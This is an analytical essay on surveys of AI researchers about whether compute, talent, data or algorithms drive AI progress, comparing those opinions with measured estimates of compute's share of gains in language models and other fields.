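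Respondents had to choose what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Of the respondents, 52% chose to hire people, about a fifth chose more or better compute, and a similar share chose to collect or clean data. The hiring figure combines two options on the questionnaire, one for researchers and one for programmers or engineers. Even if the votes had been split evenly between those options, each would have had slightly more than compute.

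Respondents also said how often in the past two years a shortage had made them reject, revise or abandon a project. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. They also revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in revisions between lack of compute and lack of available researchers. Three quarters of respondents (76%) had revised projects at least sometimes because they had too little compute, while 43% had never rejected a project for that reason. Researchers who are short of compute apparently run a smaller experiment more often than they give up the idea.

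The same respondents named compute more often than any other factor as a source of the field's progress, but less often than talent or data as a limit on their own work. Both can be true, partly because the questions were about different work. In the webinar, Musser divided about 160 notable models by how much compute they had used and found that language models made up nearly all of the group that used the most. Most AI researchers were not building language models, so they could credit compute with the field's progress and still say they would rather hire a colleague than get more compute.

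The factor that has contributed most to progress also may not be the one that is scarcest now. Suppose that a laboratory's compute grew 50-fold in a decade while its staff stayed the same size. Compute may well have produced most of the laboratory's improvement, but because it is now plentiful, hiring another engineer to run experiments could help more than buying more chips. Economists would say that the first judgement is about compute's total contribution and the second is about the value of one more unit.

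Researchers also choose projects that fit the resources they have. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things" and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them. This person would report few rejected projects, because an idea that needs a thousand chips would never become a project. The figures for rejected and abandoned work therefore understate how much compute shapes research. They may also understate the influence of data and talent, since people avoid topics for which they lack a dataset or an expert colleague. The survey can't show which effect is larger.

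### Academia and industry

CSET's results only partly support the assumption, common in AI policy, that universities have far too little compute. Academics reported spending significantly less on compute than people in industry for their most compute-intensive project of the past five years, but Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference in hours of use on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training.

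Gelles and colleagues preferred the measure in hours partly because more people could answer it, with 332 giving hours and 261 giving costs. Academics also more often use machines that their university already owns, for which they may enter a cost of zero, and cloud companies often give universities a discount. These are sensible reasons to distrust the dollar figures, but GPU-hours are also a poor measure of training compute, because an hour on an old consumer card counts the same as an hour on a new data-centre chip that performs many times more operations. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that academics may be using cheaper and slower chips, so academics and industry researchers who report equal hours could differ greatly in FLOP. Also, 18% of industry respondents gave neither figure, twice the share among academics. If some of them worked on very large models and could not disclose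 the details, the comparison would leave out the heaviest users in industry.

Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had outgrown their access over the past two years. They were only slightly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade, and the difference was not significant. According to Gilbert + Tobin, 35% of academics said better computing resources were a significant reason to consider moving to the private sector, while 70% said the same of better pay.

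### Heavy users rated compute higher

How much compute respondents used predicted their opinions better than where they worked did. Gelles and colleagues found that heavier users worried more about having enough compute in future and more often changed their plans for lack of it. Academics who used a great deal of compute were the most worried. Heavier users also agreed more strongly that compute had driven the past decade's progress and would drive the next decade's.

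Ratings of compute therefore partly reflect personal experience, and the average rating depends on who is in the sample. Heavy users of compute may judge its importance more accurately because they have watched models improve as the models got larger. Or they may be generalising from their own area of research, just as a light user in robotics would be. People who already expect compute to drive progress may also choose projects that need it. Respondents who want a government to buy them more chips also have a reason to rate chips as important. CSET surveyed each respondent only once, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. A survey that followed researchers as they moved from small projects to large ones could show whether their opinions changed with their work.

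If the first explanation is right, a survey made up mostly of light users will understate the role of compute in the most advanced systems. If the second is right, the heavy users are no more reliable than anyone else. Musser had a related guess about why policymakers give compute so much attention. Academics with plenty of compute tend to work at elite universities and may have better connections in Washington, so officials may hear more about it than they would from a typical researcher. He called this speculative and acknowledged the possible reply that researchers at elite universities know better which work is valuable.

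### Credit for researchers' own work

CSET's report warns, in a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote, that respondents may have expected algorithms to become more important and compute less important because this suited them, not because the field was changing. The report argues that researchers often find progress through sheer computation less interesting than progress that needs their creativity, and that they may not have fully absorbed the lesson that more compute often works better. This is the lesson of Sutton's essay, and Michael Nielsen's notes on it quote Sutton's remark that building human knowledge into a system is "personally satisfying to the researcher".

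The answers about the past decade count against a simple version of this explanation. Respondents who wanted to flatter themselves could have credited better algorithms or more researchers, but those two factors drew the least strong agreement. Researcher effort also had the lowest median in ESPAI in 2016 and 2022. CSET could reply that people have less room to flatter themselves about the past, because by 2022 researchers had seen large models overtake smaller ones, while nobody could yet disprove a hopeful guess about the 2030s.

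The expected shift can also be explained without vanity. A few months earlier, Lohn and Musser had forecast a slowdown in compute in CSET's *AI and Compute*, and they thought researchers would need to turn to more efficient methods. A respondent who agreed should have rated compute lower and algorithms higher for the future, as the table shows. That prediction could be correct even if self-interest produced it. CSET could have tested for self-interest by asking how much compute people expected the largest models of 2032 to use. If those who expected continued rapid growth still shifted their agreement from compute to algorithms, self-interest would be a more plausible explanation.

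Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll is a small check on whether people favour their own discipline. About 81 respondents selected cognitive science, but only 14 gave psychology or cognitive science as their discipline, while 107 gave computer science. Most of the support for cognitive science therefore came from other disciplines. Whole brain emulation is the better example of a group favouring its own interests, because the enthusiasts for general intelligence liked it and the most-cited authors did not.

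Self-regard is most likely to have affected answers about the success of the respondent's own best project, because respondents who called talent unimportant would have been saying that their own skills had mattered little. It is less likely to have affected answers to the question about a doubled budget, which involved hiring other people, and talent still came first there.

Researchers can credit people for progress and still understand scaling. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) quotes a September 2025 interview in which Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". The models learn from text that people wrote, and a researcher who rates data or expertise highly may be thinking of that human contribution.

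### The argument for investing in talent

CSET concluded that compute is not "an all-purpose lever for promoting AI progress" and that governments should combine spending on it with policies to train and attract talented people. At the time, the United States was planning a national research resource that would give academics computing power and data. In the webinar, Musser favoured admitting more skilled immigrants as the quickest way to increase talent. He also said some people involved in policy had privately told him they could not take that message to their bosses.

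CSET also warned that handing out compute widely could increase inequality. The respondents who most wanted more compute already used the most, so they might also take up most of any new supply. This worry is reasonable, but it rests on what people said they wanted. Some light users may have kept their projects small because they didn't expect to get more compute, and might expand them if large machines became available. Giving free compute to a random selection of applicants would test this directly.

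Respondents were more interested in public compute than the headline suggests. When CSET asked which government-provided resources they would find useful, 325 selected grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people prefer flexible resources. A grant can pay for anything and compute can run any program, whereas a government dataset or a team of outside engineers suits only some projects.

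The webinar's moderator raised the main objection to the policy conclusion by asking whether language models were simply the most important part of AI, which would make the needs of the average researcher irrelevant. Musser replied that governments usually fund a range of basic research and let industry expand what works, rather than deciding in advance which research will prove most valuable. He also doubted that China's government saw language models as quite so strategic. In an opinion article for *The Hill*, he urged commentators to respond to the whole field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models".

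That is a good argument about how to support a broad field of research. It is a much weaker argument about what drives the most capable systems, because a survey counts every researcher equally, however much their work advances those systems. Gelles and colleagues made the same distinction in their conclusion, writing that compute was holding back progress towards more general models and that this affected only a small minority of AI researchers.

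## Surveys asking whether scaling up is enough

Two other surveys asked researchers whether existing methods, given far more resources, would be enough to reach a very ambitious goal. In both, a large majority said no. A researcher could give that answer and still consider compute an important driver of progress.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. In all, 480 people completed the survey, but the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that condition. Academics made up 73% of respondents and industry researchers 22%. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and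 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

The survey asked respondents whether larger versions of the methods already in use, run with as much compute and data as might become available before 2100, would be enough to solve in practice "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% agreed, including those who agreed weakly. On average, respondents predicted that 47% of their colleagues would agree, which was their largest error on any statement in the survey.

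The word "any" makes the statement hard to accept, since even someone who expects larger models to solve 99 out of 100 important problems should disagree with it. The time limit is generous, though, because disagreeing meant believing that even the computers of 2099 would not be enough without new techniques.

### What researchers believed about their colleagues

Respondents predicted their colleagues' answers by choosing one of five ranges, each 20 percentage points wide, and Michael et al. averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. The statements below are shortened.

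| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | 72% | 58% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 31–38% |
| Some important problems will require strong assumptions that experts build in | 51% | 32–39% |

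People who don't know what others think tend to guess near the middle, which pulls the average prediction towards 50%. Michael and colleagues mention this as a possible source of error. It fits the first three rows but not the last two, where the true figure was about 50% and respondents guessed well below it.

Guessing would also have to be extremely common to explain the whole error on scaling. Suppose everyone who knew the field's opinion chose the lowest range, which counts as 10%, and those who guessed averaged 50%. For the overall average to reach 47%, more than nine in ten respondents would have to be guessing. More likely, many researchers really believed scaling had wide support. They may have judged their colleagues by the papers and posts that got the most attention, which in 2022 were often about very large models.

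About five in six respondents who took a side rejected the strong claim about scaling, but anyone who judged expert opinion from the public debate in 2022 would have thought the field was evenly split. This misjudgement may also have affected the survey answers. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the answers as something between sincere belief and a signal of which camp a respondent belongs to. A researcher who thought half the field had come to believe in scaling might have disagreed partly in protest, so the 17% agreement figure could be somewhat too low as a measure of belief.

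### Contributing and sufficing

The same 327 people had to choose one likely source of the most influential advances of the next ten years, a choice that neither CSET nor Müller and Bostrom had required. "Problem formulation and task design", which covers how researchers define what a system should do, came first with 33%. Respondents had expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer. Some of those predictions are unreliable because a fifth of the people who ranked the options seem to have ranked them in reverse, and Michael and colleagues flipped those rankings.

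Of the respondents who took a side, 57% agreed that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Only 17% thought scaling would be enough to solve even the problems of NLP. If the two percentages describe the same people, at least 40% thought large models were a significant step but that scaling them up would not be enough. This figure is approximate because each percentage excludes people who gave no opinion on that statement.

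CSET's respondents showed a similar combination that summer, when they put compute first for the past decade and fourth for the next.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, surveyed its whole community for a report by 24 senior researchers on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey received 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from corporate researchers. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and just over half were in North America.

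The 76% may be based on well under 475 people, because AAAI let respondents choose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31% (about 150) chose robots and other AI systems with bodies. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the sampling error would be five to seven percentage points either way, which still leaves a clear majority. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because people with strong opinions about AGI, in either direction, were probably more likely to choose that theme.

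Journalists described the question in several incompatible ways:

- Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* made it about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.
- TechSpot made it about "adding more computing power and data" to current models.
- Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* made it about whether neural networks alone would be enough.

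A researcher could easily give different answers to these versions. Someone who expects AGI to come from scaled-up robots that learn by trial and error would call LLMs a dead end, but might still consider current approaches as a whole promising. TechSpot's version is the most misleading about how experts rated compute, because it turns a judgement about methods into one about chips and data.

Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents were thinking of missing methods. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. AAAI's members include many specialists in such techniques, so researchers who train large models might well give a lower figure. Respondents also valued research on neural networks. When AAAI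 asked how to make systems more factual, 73% called research on new neural network designs important or very important, making it the most popular of six options. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, and some other researchers predict that AGI, if anyone achieves it, will combine neural networks with structured reasoning.

The panel gave compute a good deal of credit. The chapter on reasoning lists "leaps in computing power" among the things that made new ways of learning from data possible. In her introduction, Rossi writes that more and more researchers work at companies because they can more easily get the hardware they need there.

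No survey seems to have asked a comparable question in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review of forecasting methods, covers expert surveys about when AGI might arrive and how much it would change society. It notes that results vary substantially with question wording, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Both cautions also apply to the scaling question.

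### A researcher who credits compute and wants a new method

A researcher could credit compute with 80% of the past decade's gains and still have good reason to tell AAAI that scaling is very unlikely to produce AGI. She might think that human-level AI must keep learning after its training ends, an ability that The Decoder lists among the gaps the AAAI panel identified, and that current methods have a 10% chance of acquiring it through scaling.

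Her answer doesn't depend on her estimate that compute produced 80% of past gains. A colleague who credits compute with only 20%, but agrees with her about continual learning, should give the same answer. AAAI would count both in the 76%, although they disagree sharply about how much compute has mattered.

A researcher who thinks human-level AI requires a method not yet invented might even expect compute to become more important. She might think the new method will need 100 times as much training compute as the largest models use now. She would then consider human-level AI nearly impossible without more compute and unlikely without the new method. She could give compute a very high rating in the ESPAI or CSET survey and still reject the claim that scaling is enough.

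Some leaders of AI companies work on a similar assumption. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that about half of his company's effort goes into scaling. That split suggests he thinks scaling is important but isn't certain it is enough. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sceptical, saying that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The word "just" still leaves room for a large contribution from compute.

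Respondents who agreed that scaling is enough didn't necessarily rate compute highly either. Michael and colleagues combined compute and data in their statement, so a respondent who thought that nearly all the gains from scaling came from data could have agreed with it.

### When doubts about scaling do discount compute

Some researchers may have answered "unlikely" because they thought extra compute no longer achieved much. That is a low estimate of compute's contribution, and later results could provide evidence against it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, came close to this view when he told Live Science that the gains from scaling since soon after GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". According to Live Science, some respondents also cited benchmark scores that had levelled off and GPT-5, which OpenAI had still not released.

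OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five months after AAAI published its report. Progress since GPT-4 has been far from incremental on at least one measure. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR later corrected a fault in its method that had modestly inflated recent values, but this makes little difference to a gain of this size.

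These results refute the idea that AI had stalled by early 2025. They are weaker evidence against Russell, who was talking specifically about gains from scaling. *AGI, ASI, A*I* points out that reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, and the use of tools such as web search both became widespread after GPT-4. It asks where AI would be if researchers had decided three years earlier that they needed nothing else. A sceptic can credit these new methods with most of the improvement since GPT-4.

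That defence only partly works, because reasoning models are a way of using more computation. Laboratories spend compute training these models to reason and again each time the models answer a question. Reasoning models also fit Sutton's description of methods that can use more computation. Whether their success counts for or against scaling depends largely on whether "scaling" means making the same kind of model bigger or spending more compute in any way that works. If Russell meant only bigger models, METR's figures don't test his claim, because they don't separate the effect of size from that of better training.

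Live Science also presented the Chinese company DeepSeek as a setback for scaling, because it had matched expensive American models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek's result shows that better methods can replace some compute, but not that more compute achieves little, since a laboratory that copies those methods can spend the savings on training a stronger model.

The clearest sign that respondents to the NLP survey discounted scaling is that 72% said the field focused too much on it. This answer may have had more to do with who does the scaling than with how well it works. People who gave it were more likely to think that private firms had too much influence (a correlation of 0.43) and to worry about the carbon footprint of large models (0.38). Among all respondents, 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years, and 74% thought that private firms had too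 much influence. Many of those who criticized the focus on scaling probably expected large models to keep succeeding but wanted the field to spend more time on other things.

Rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that the 76% of AAAI's respondents were wrong about AGI either. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, experts don't agree on what AGI is, and there is no clear way to measure it. Even if everyone agreed that a system had reached AGI, they would still have to decide whether it used methods that the respondents would have called "current" in early 2025. Reasoning models were available by then, so some respondents probably counted them as a current approach while others saw them as the start of a new one.

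## Surveys asking what more compute, or less, would do

Someone who doubts that scaling is enough may still expect more compute to speed up research a great deal. A few surveys have asked researchers about this directly, by having them imagine unlimited compute, ten times their current compute, or a tenth of it. These questions concern the pace of future research, whereas ESPAI's question about inputs concerned past progress.

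### Unlimited compute for everyone

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences for *Forecasting Transformative AI*: ICML and IJCAI, held back to back in Stockholm, and a conference on human-level AI (HLAI) in Prague that included the annual meeting on artificial general intelligence. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses (40%), 45 of them from HLAI. This response rate is much higher than ESPAI's or CSET's, but it excludes people who declined to give an address.

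Respondents estimated how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computational resources. Of the 164 respondents, 84 (51.2%) expected progress to be at least twice as fast. The sampling error is about plus or minus eight percentage points, so the true share could be a little under half.

Doubling the pace may sound modest for an unlimited supply. A simple model shows what it implies. Suppose that part of the time progress takes is due to limited compute, and that unlimited compute would remove exactly that part:

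share of time due to limited compute = 1 − (1 ÷ speed-up)

On this reading, a doubling of speed means that limited compute accounts for half of the time progress takes, and a tenfold speed-up means it accounts for 90%. So about half of the respondents (51.2%) attributed at least half of that time to limited compute. That is a substantial weight, but the figure combines people who expected a doubling with any who expected far more.

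Respondents may also interpret "unlimited" in very different ways. One might imagine training a network of any size in an afternoon, which is about the size of the model. Another might imagine never having to queue for the university's cluster and think about how many more experiments they could run.

### The forecast that the 2018 trend would continue

The same page of the questionnaire included a graph that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had published that year. It showed, on a logarithmic scale, that the compute used to train milestone AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous six years. (Lohn and Musser give 3.4 months for the same trend.) Respondents gave the probability that the trend would continue for five years and for ten. Their aggregate probability for ten years was above 75%.

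A doubling every 3.5 months is growth of about 11-fold a year. Ten years of it multiplies compute by about 21 billion.

Actual growth fell behind the 2018 trend almost at once. That trend multiplies compute by about 1.6 million in six years, but Lohn and Musser put the increase at only 600,000-fold for one of the largest models of 2020, eight years after AlexNet. This implies an average doubling time of five months. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for the largest models was similar, at four- to fivefold growth a year. Ten years at that pace multiplies compute by between one and ten million, at least 2,000 times less than the 2018 trend would have.

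If respondents meant the trend as plotted, they greatly overestimated how fast compute would grow. They may have meant only that compute would keep growing exponentially, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the result as the probability of "continuing exponential increases" in computational resources. Respondents who read the question that way have been right so far, with two years of the ten left, because compute has kept growing exponentially, though more slowly. Some of the confidence was probably too high under either reading. In the survey's four calibration questions about near-term milestones, 41 of the 157 respondents with relevant expertise gave at least one probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

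These respondents did not expect too little compute on either reading. Yet their median date for a 50% chance that a single system could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for was 50 years away. Anyone who expected 21 billion times as much compute within ten years, and also thought compute decisive, should have named a much earlier date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested whether forecasts varied with respondents' job, region, conference and gender, but did not report testing whether they varied with the answers on compute. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the people who expected the most compute also expected the earliest dates.

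Forecasters in 2025 were more cautious about growth. In its pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR surveyed eight experts with experience in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). It asked how likely effective compute was to grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the part of effective compute most likely to speed up.

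### Compute for the final model and compute for experiments

AI companies need compute for the training run that produces a finished model and for the many smaller runs that researchers use to find out what works. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for the AI Futures Project, sketches a typical month at a leading company. Most of the compute goes into one big training run. Teams share the rest, and each trains a small model about once a week, after testing its code on even smaller ones. The best ideas move up to larger tests and eventually into the big run.

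The effect of training compute is fairly easy to observe, because companies release models of several sizes that share the same methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both, each doubling of training compute lengthened the tasks a model could complete by roughly the same proportion. Nobody has a similar comparison for the compute used in experiments, which would require two companies that differed only in their experiment budgets.

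The same paper treats experiment compute as an input to algorithmic progress, so a larger experiment budget counts toward effective compute as better algorithms, not as more training compute.

A cut in training compute weakens the next model immediately, while a cut in experiment compute slows the search for better methods, which does more harm over time. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's effective compute doubled 12 times in ten years, with eight doublings from training compute and four from algorithms. Suppose also that a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow its algorithmic progress to 60% of the former pace, and that all the trends continue for another ten years.

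| Tenfold cut in | Doublings lost after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Experiment compute | 0.16 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

An employee asked about the next year should say that the training cut is about 20 times worse than the other cut, but over twenty years the two are nearly equally bad. An answer about one kind of compute therefore can't be used as an answer about the other, even when the same person is asked about a cut of the same size.

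Researchers can also adapt to a small experiment budget by choosing their tests more carefully or running them on smaller models. They are less able to adapt when the final training run shrinks, because they have already settled on their methods by then.

### A tenth of the compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls to estimate how much a shortage of experiment compute would slow research. One question asked how much slower respondents' "overall research progress" would be with "10% as much compute" as they had at the time. The other asked how much faster progress would be with "10x as much compute".

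| Poll | Respondents | With ten times the compute | With a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 185 | Between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, towards the upper end | Not reported |
| Slack, AI safety researchers | 6 | 1.18 times as fast | 0.6 times as fast |

The figures are medians. The six safety researchers' answers for a tenth of the compute ranged from 0.2 (a fifth of the current pace) to 1 (no slowdown). Kokotajlo and Lifland call the polls informal and nonscientific, and neither poll was a sample of people at the leading AI companies.

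Researchers expected a cut in compute to slow research more than an equal proportional increase would speed it up. If a tenth of the compute would leave research at 60% of its pace, and an increase had the same proportional effect as a cut, ten times the compute would make research 1.67 times as fast. The safety researchers' median estimate was 1.18. Such answers make sense from people who already have most of the compute their current projects can use. A survey that asked only about extra compute could therefore make compute look unimportant to people whose research would slow considerably if they lost it.

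The safety researchers' figure of 0.6 is close to what economic data on the whole field would predict. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* gives an elasticity of 0.2, which implies that a tenth of the computing resources would leave 63% of research output. With only six respondents, the match may be luck. If the elasticity is constant, the 0.6 also implies a loss of about 26% from a fourfold cut, far below the 60% that ESPAI's median respondent gave in 2022 for hardware prices that had fallen a quarter as far. ESPAI's respondents were imagining more expensive computing for the entire field, including its largest models, whereas the safety researchers were thinking of their own work.

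The word "your" in the poll questions probably lowered the estimates. If only one researcher loses 90% of her compute, she can switch to a project that needs less and keep using discoveries by better-equipped colleagues. There would be fewer of those discoveries if everyone at her company lost 90%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at the leading companies depended more on compute than the people polled did, so they lowered the 60% to 40%. Lowering the figure was reasonable, since CSET found that heavy users of compute worried more about having enough. The size of the cut was a guess, although a summary table in *Takeoff Forecast* attributes the 40% to a survey.

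The guess greatly affects their forecast. They imagine a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster with the same chips, so each hour of work has a thirtieth of the compute. They estimate that this would reduce progress per hour of work to 22% of its present level, making the overall pace nearly seven times as fast as now (30 × 22%). Without the adjustment, the rule of proportions gives 47% and a pace 14 times as fast as now.

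### Far more labour with the same compute

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is the nearest thing to a survey of people at leading AI companies. It is based on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees. The interviewers described a world in which AI replaces each employee with 30 copies, each working 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments and training "is basically increasing at the rate it's been increasing". They didn't ask about having less total compute, but labour rises 900-fold in this scenario, so each unit of labour has a nine-hundredth of the compute it would otherwise have.

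The five interviewees estimated that AI capabilities would then advance between about 1.5 and 20 times as fast, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting to run. The interviewers asked about bottlenecks in general, although they had mentioned compute when describing the scenario.

If 900 times as much labour speeds up research at most 20-fold, that suggests something else is holding it back. Compute is only part of the shortfall, because 30 copies of the same person would duplicate some of each other's work, and some projects wait on data from the physical world. Running more small experiments would help only partly. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the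 much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models might have dropped it.

The interviewees disagreed about whether the shortage would get worse with time. One thought three years' worth of progress would come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth only about three times as fast, which would be consistent with the easy improvements running out first. Two others expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods.

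These numbers are very rough. Forethought found the interviewees through existing professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviewees' answers are also not very consistent. When they separately estimated the gains from sources such as fewer bugs and better experiments, Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that these gains multiply to an average speed-up of about 14 times. When they estimated the total directly, the average was about 5 times.

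Answers about a tenfold shortage of compute may or may not apply to a 900-fold one, depending on how well labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In its basic model, researchers and compute can replace each other fairly easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI models, they can't, and extra labour achieves less and less without more compute. A realistic test needs more compute as the best AI models grow, so a laboratory with ten times the compute may be able to run no more of these tests than before. The data don't settle which of the paper's two models is right.

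The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will match the best human coders at AI companies while being faster and cheaper. Its model at first counted only labour, not experiment compute, as a source of better software. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds experiment compute, and this change alone moved the forecast about a year later. By the forecasters' revised estimate, leaving out experiment compute had made their date too early, whereas experts who neglect compute are usually said to give dates that are too late.

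## How the ratings compare with measured contributions to progress

Measurements of compute's share of AI progress range from about a third to about 95%, so whether researchers gave it too little weight depends on which measurement is used. Some of that range is due to noisy data, but much of it comes from different ways of dividing credit between compute and the algorithms that use it.

### The basic equation

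Most attempts to divide the credit start from some version of this equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + algorithmic quality

The number k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute. Researchers estimate it by comparing models of different sizes that a company trained with the same methods. They then take the total rise in capability over several years, subtract the part due to growing compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder with the Solow residual, the growth in output that extra labour and machinery can't explain, which economists use as a measure of technical change.

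A residual includes everything the compute figures leave out, so cleaner training data and computation the company didn't report both count as algorithmic progress. The equation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models, which is doubtful.

In early estimates, hardware and algorithms both contributed substantially to progress. In a 2013 analysis cited by Brundage, Katja Grace, who later led ESPAI, found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware in several areas of computing, so hardware accounted for half to two thirds of the combined gain. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They concluded that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply,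 and that neither is negligible.

### Computing power and performance in five fields

A simpler method is to plot performance against computing power and see how closely they move together. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) did this for two games and three practical applications. The last column below gives the share of the variation in performance that computing power explains statistically. Elo points are the units of chess ratings.

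| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 for each forecast length | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 33 | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

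These percentages are shares of the variation in performance, not shares of progress. Programs improved while computers got faster, so a chart of performance against computing power also captures some of the effect of better programs. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they credit computing power together with the algorithmic changes needed to harness it. In chess, the effect of better programs could be large. Their analysis leaves only 12% of the variation in chess performance for everything except computing power, but they cite a calculation that a modern chess program on a single 1994 desktop computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with a supercomputer.

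Their argument that computing power causes the improvement rests mainly on engineers' experiments. American weather forecasters, for example, can let a model run for twice as long and check whether its predictions improve before they ask for a bigger machine. Such tests are good evidence that more computing helps, but they don't show what share of the gains it supplied, such as the 88% figure for chess. The protein-folding result is especially weak, because only 5 of about 200 papers reported enough to calculate how much computing they had used.

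Each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same improvement. This finding is more useful for judging the surveys, and it supports the logarithm in the basic equation. Thompson and colleagues also compare Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the machines that beat the human champions. AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue had twenty years earlier, because its chips were about 100 times better and it had about 75 times as many processors. Measured in doublings, better chips accounted for just over half of that increase, a much larger share than in the biggest training runs after 2012.

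### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard collection called Penn Treebank. They began with a scaling law, an equation for how a model's error falls as the model and its training text grow. They then let better methods stretch both resources a little further each year:

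error = A ÷ (model size × e^(a × years))^α + B ÷ (training text × e^(b × years))^β

Here a and b are the yearly rates of algorithmic progress, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. Algorithms therefore contributed about 14 doublings and compute about 20, which makes compute's share 58%. A second method, which divides the predicted fall in error between the two, attributed 60% to 95% of it to compute.

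Compute in these figures means both larger models and more training text. Model size accounts for 49% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3 under the second method, more text for 32% and better algorithms for 19%. ESPAI listed data as a separate input, so a respondent's view that data mattered as much as hardware could be consistent with these figures.

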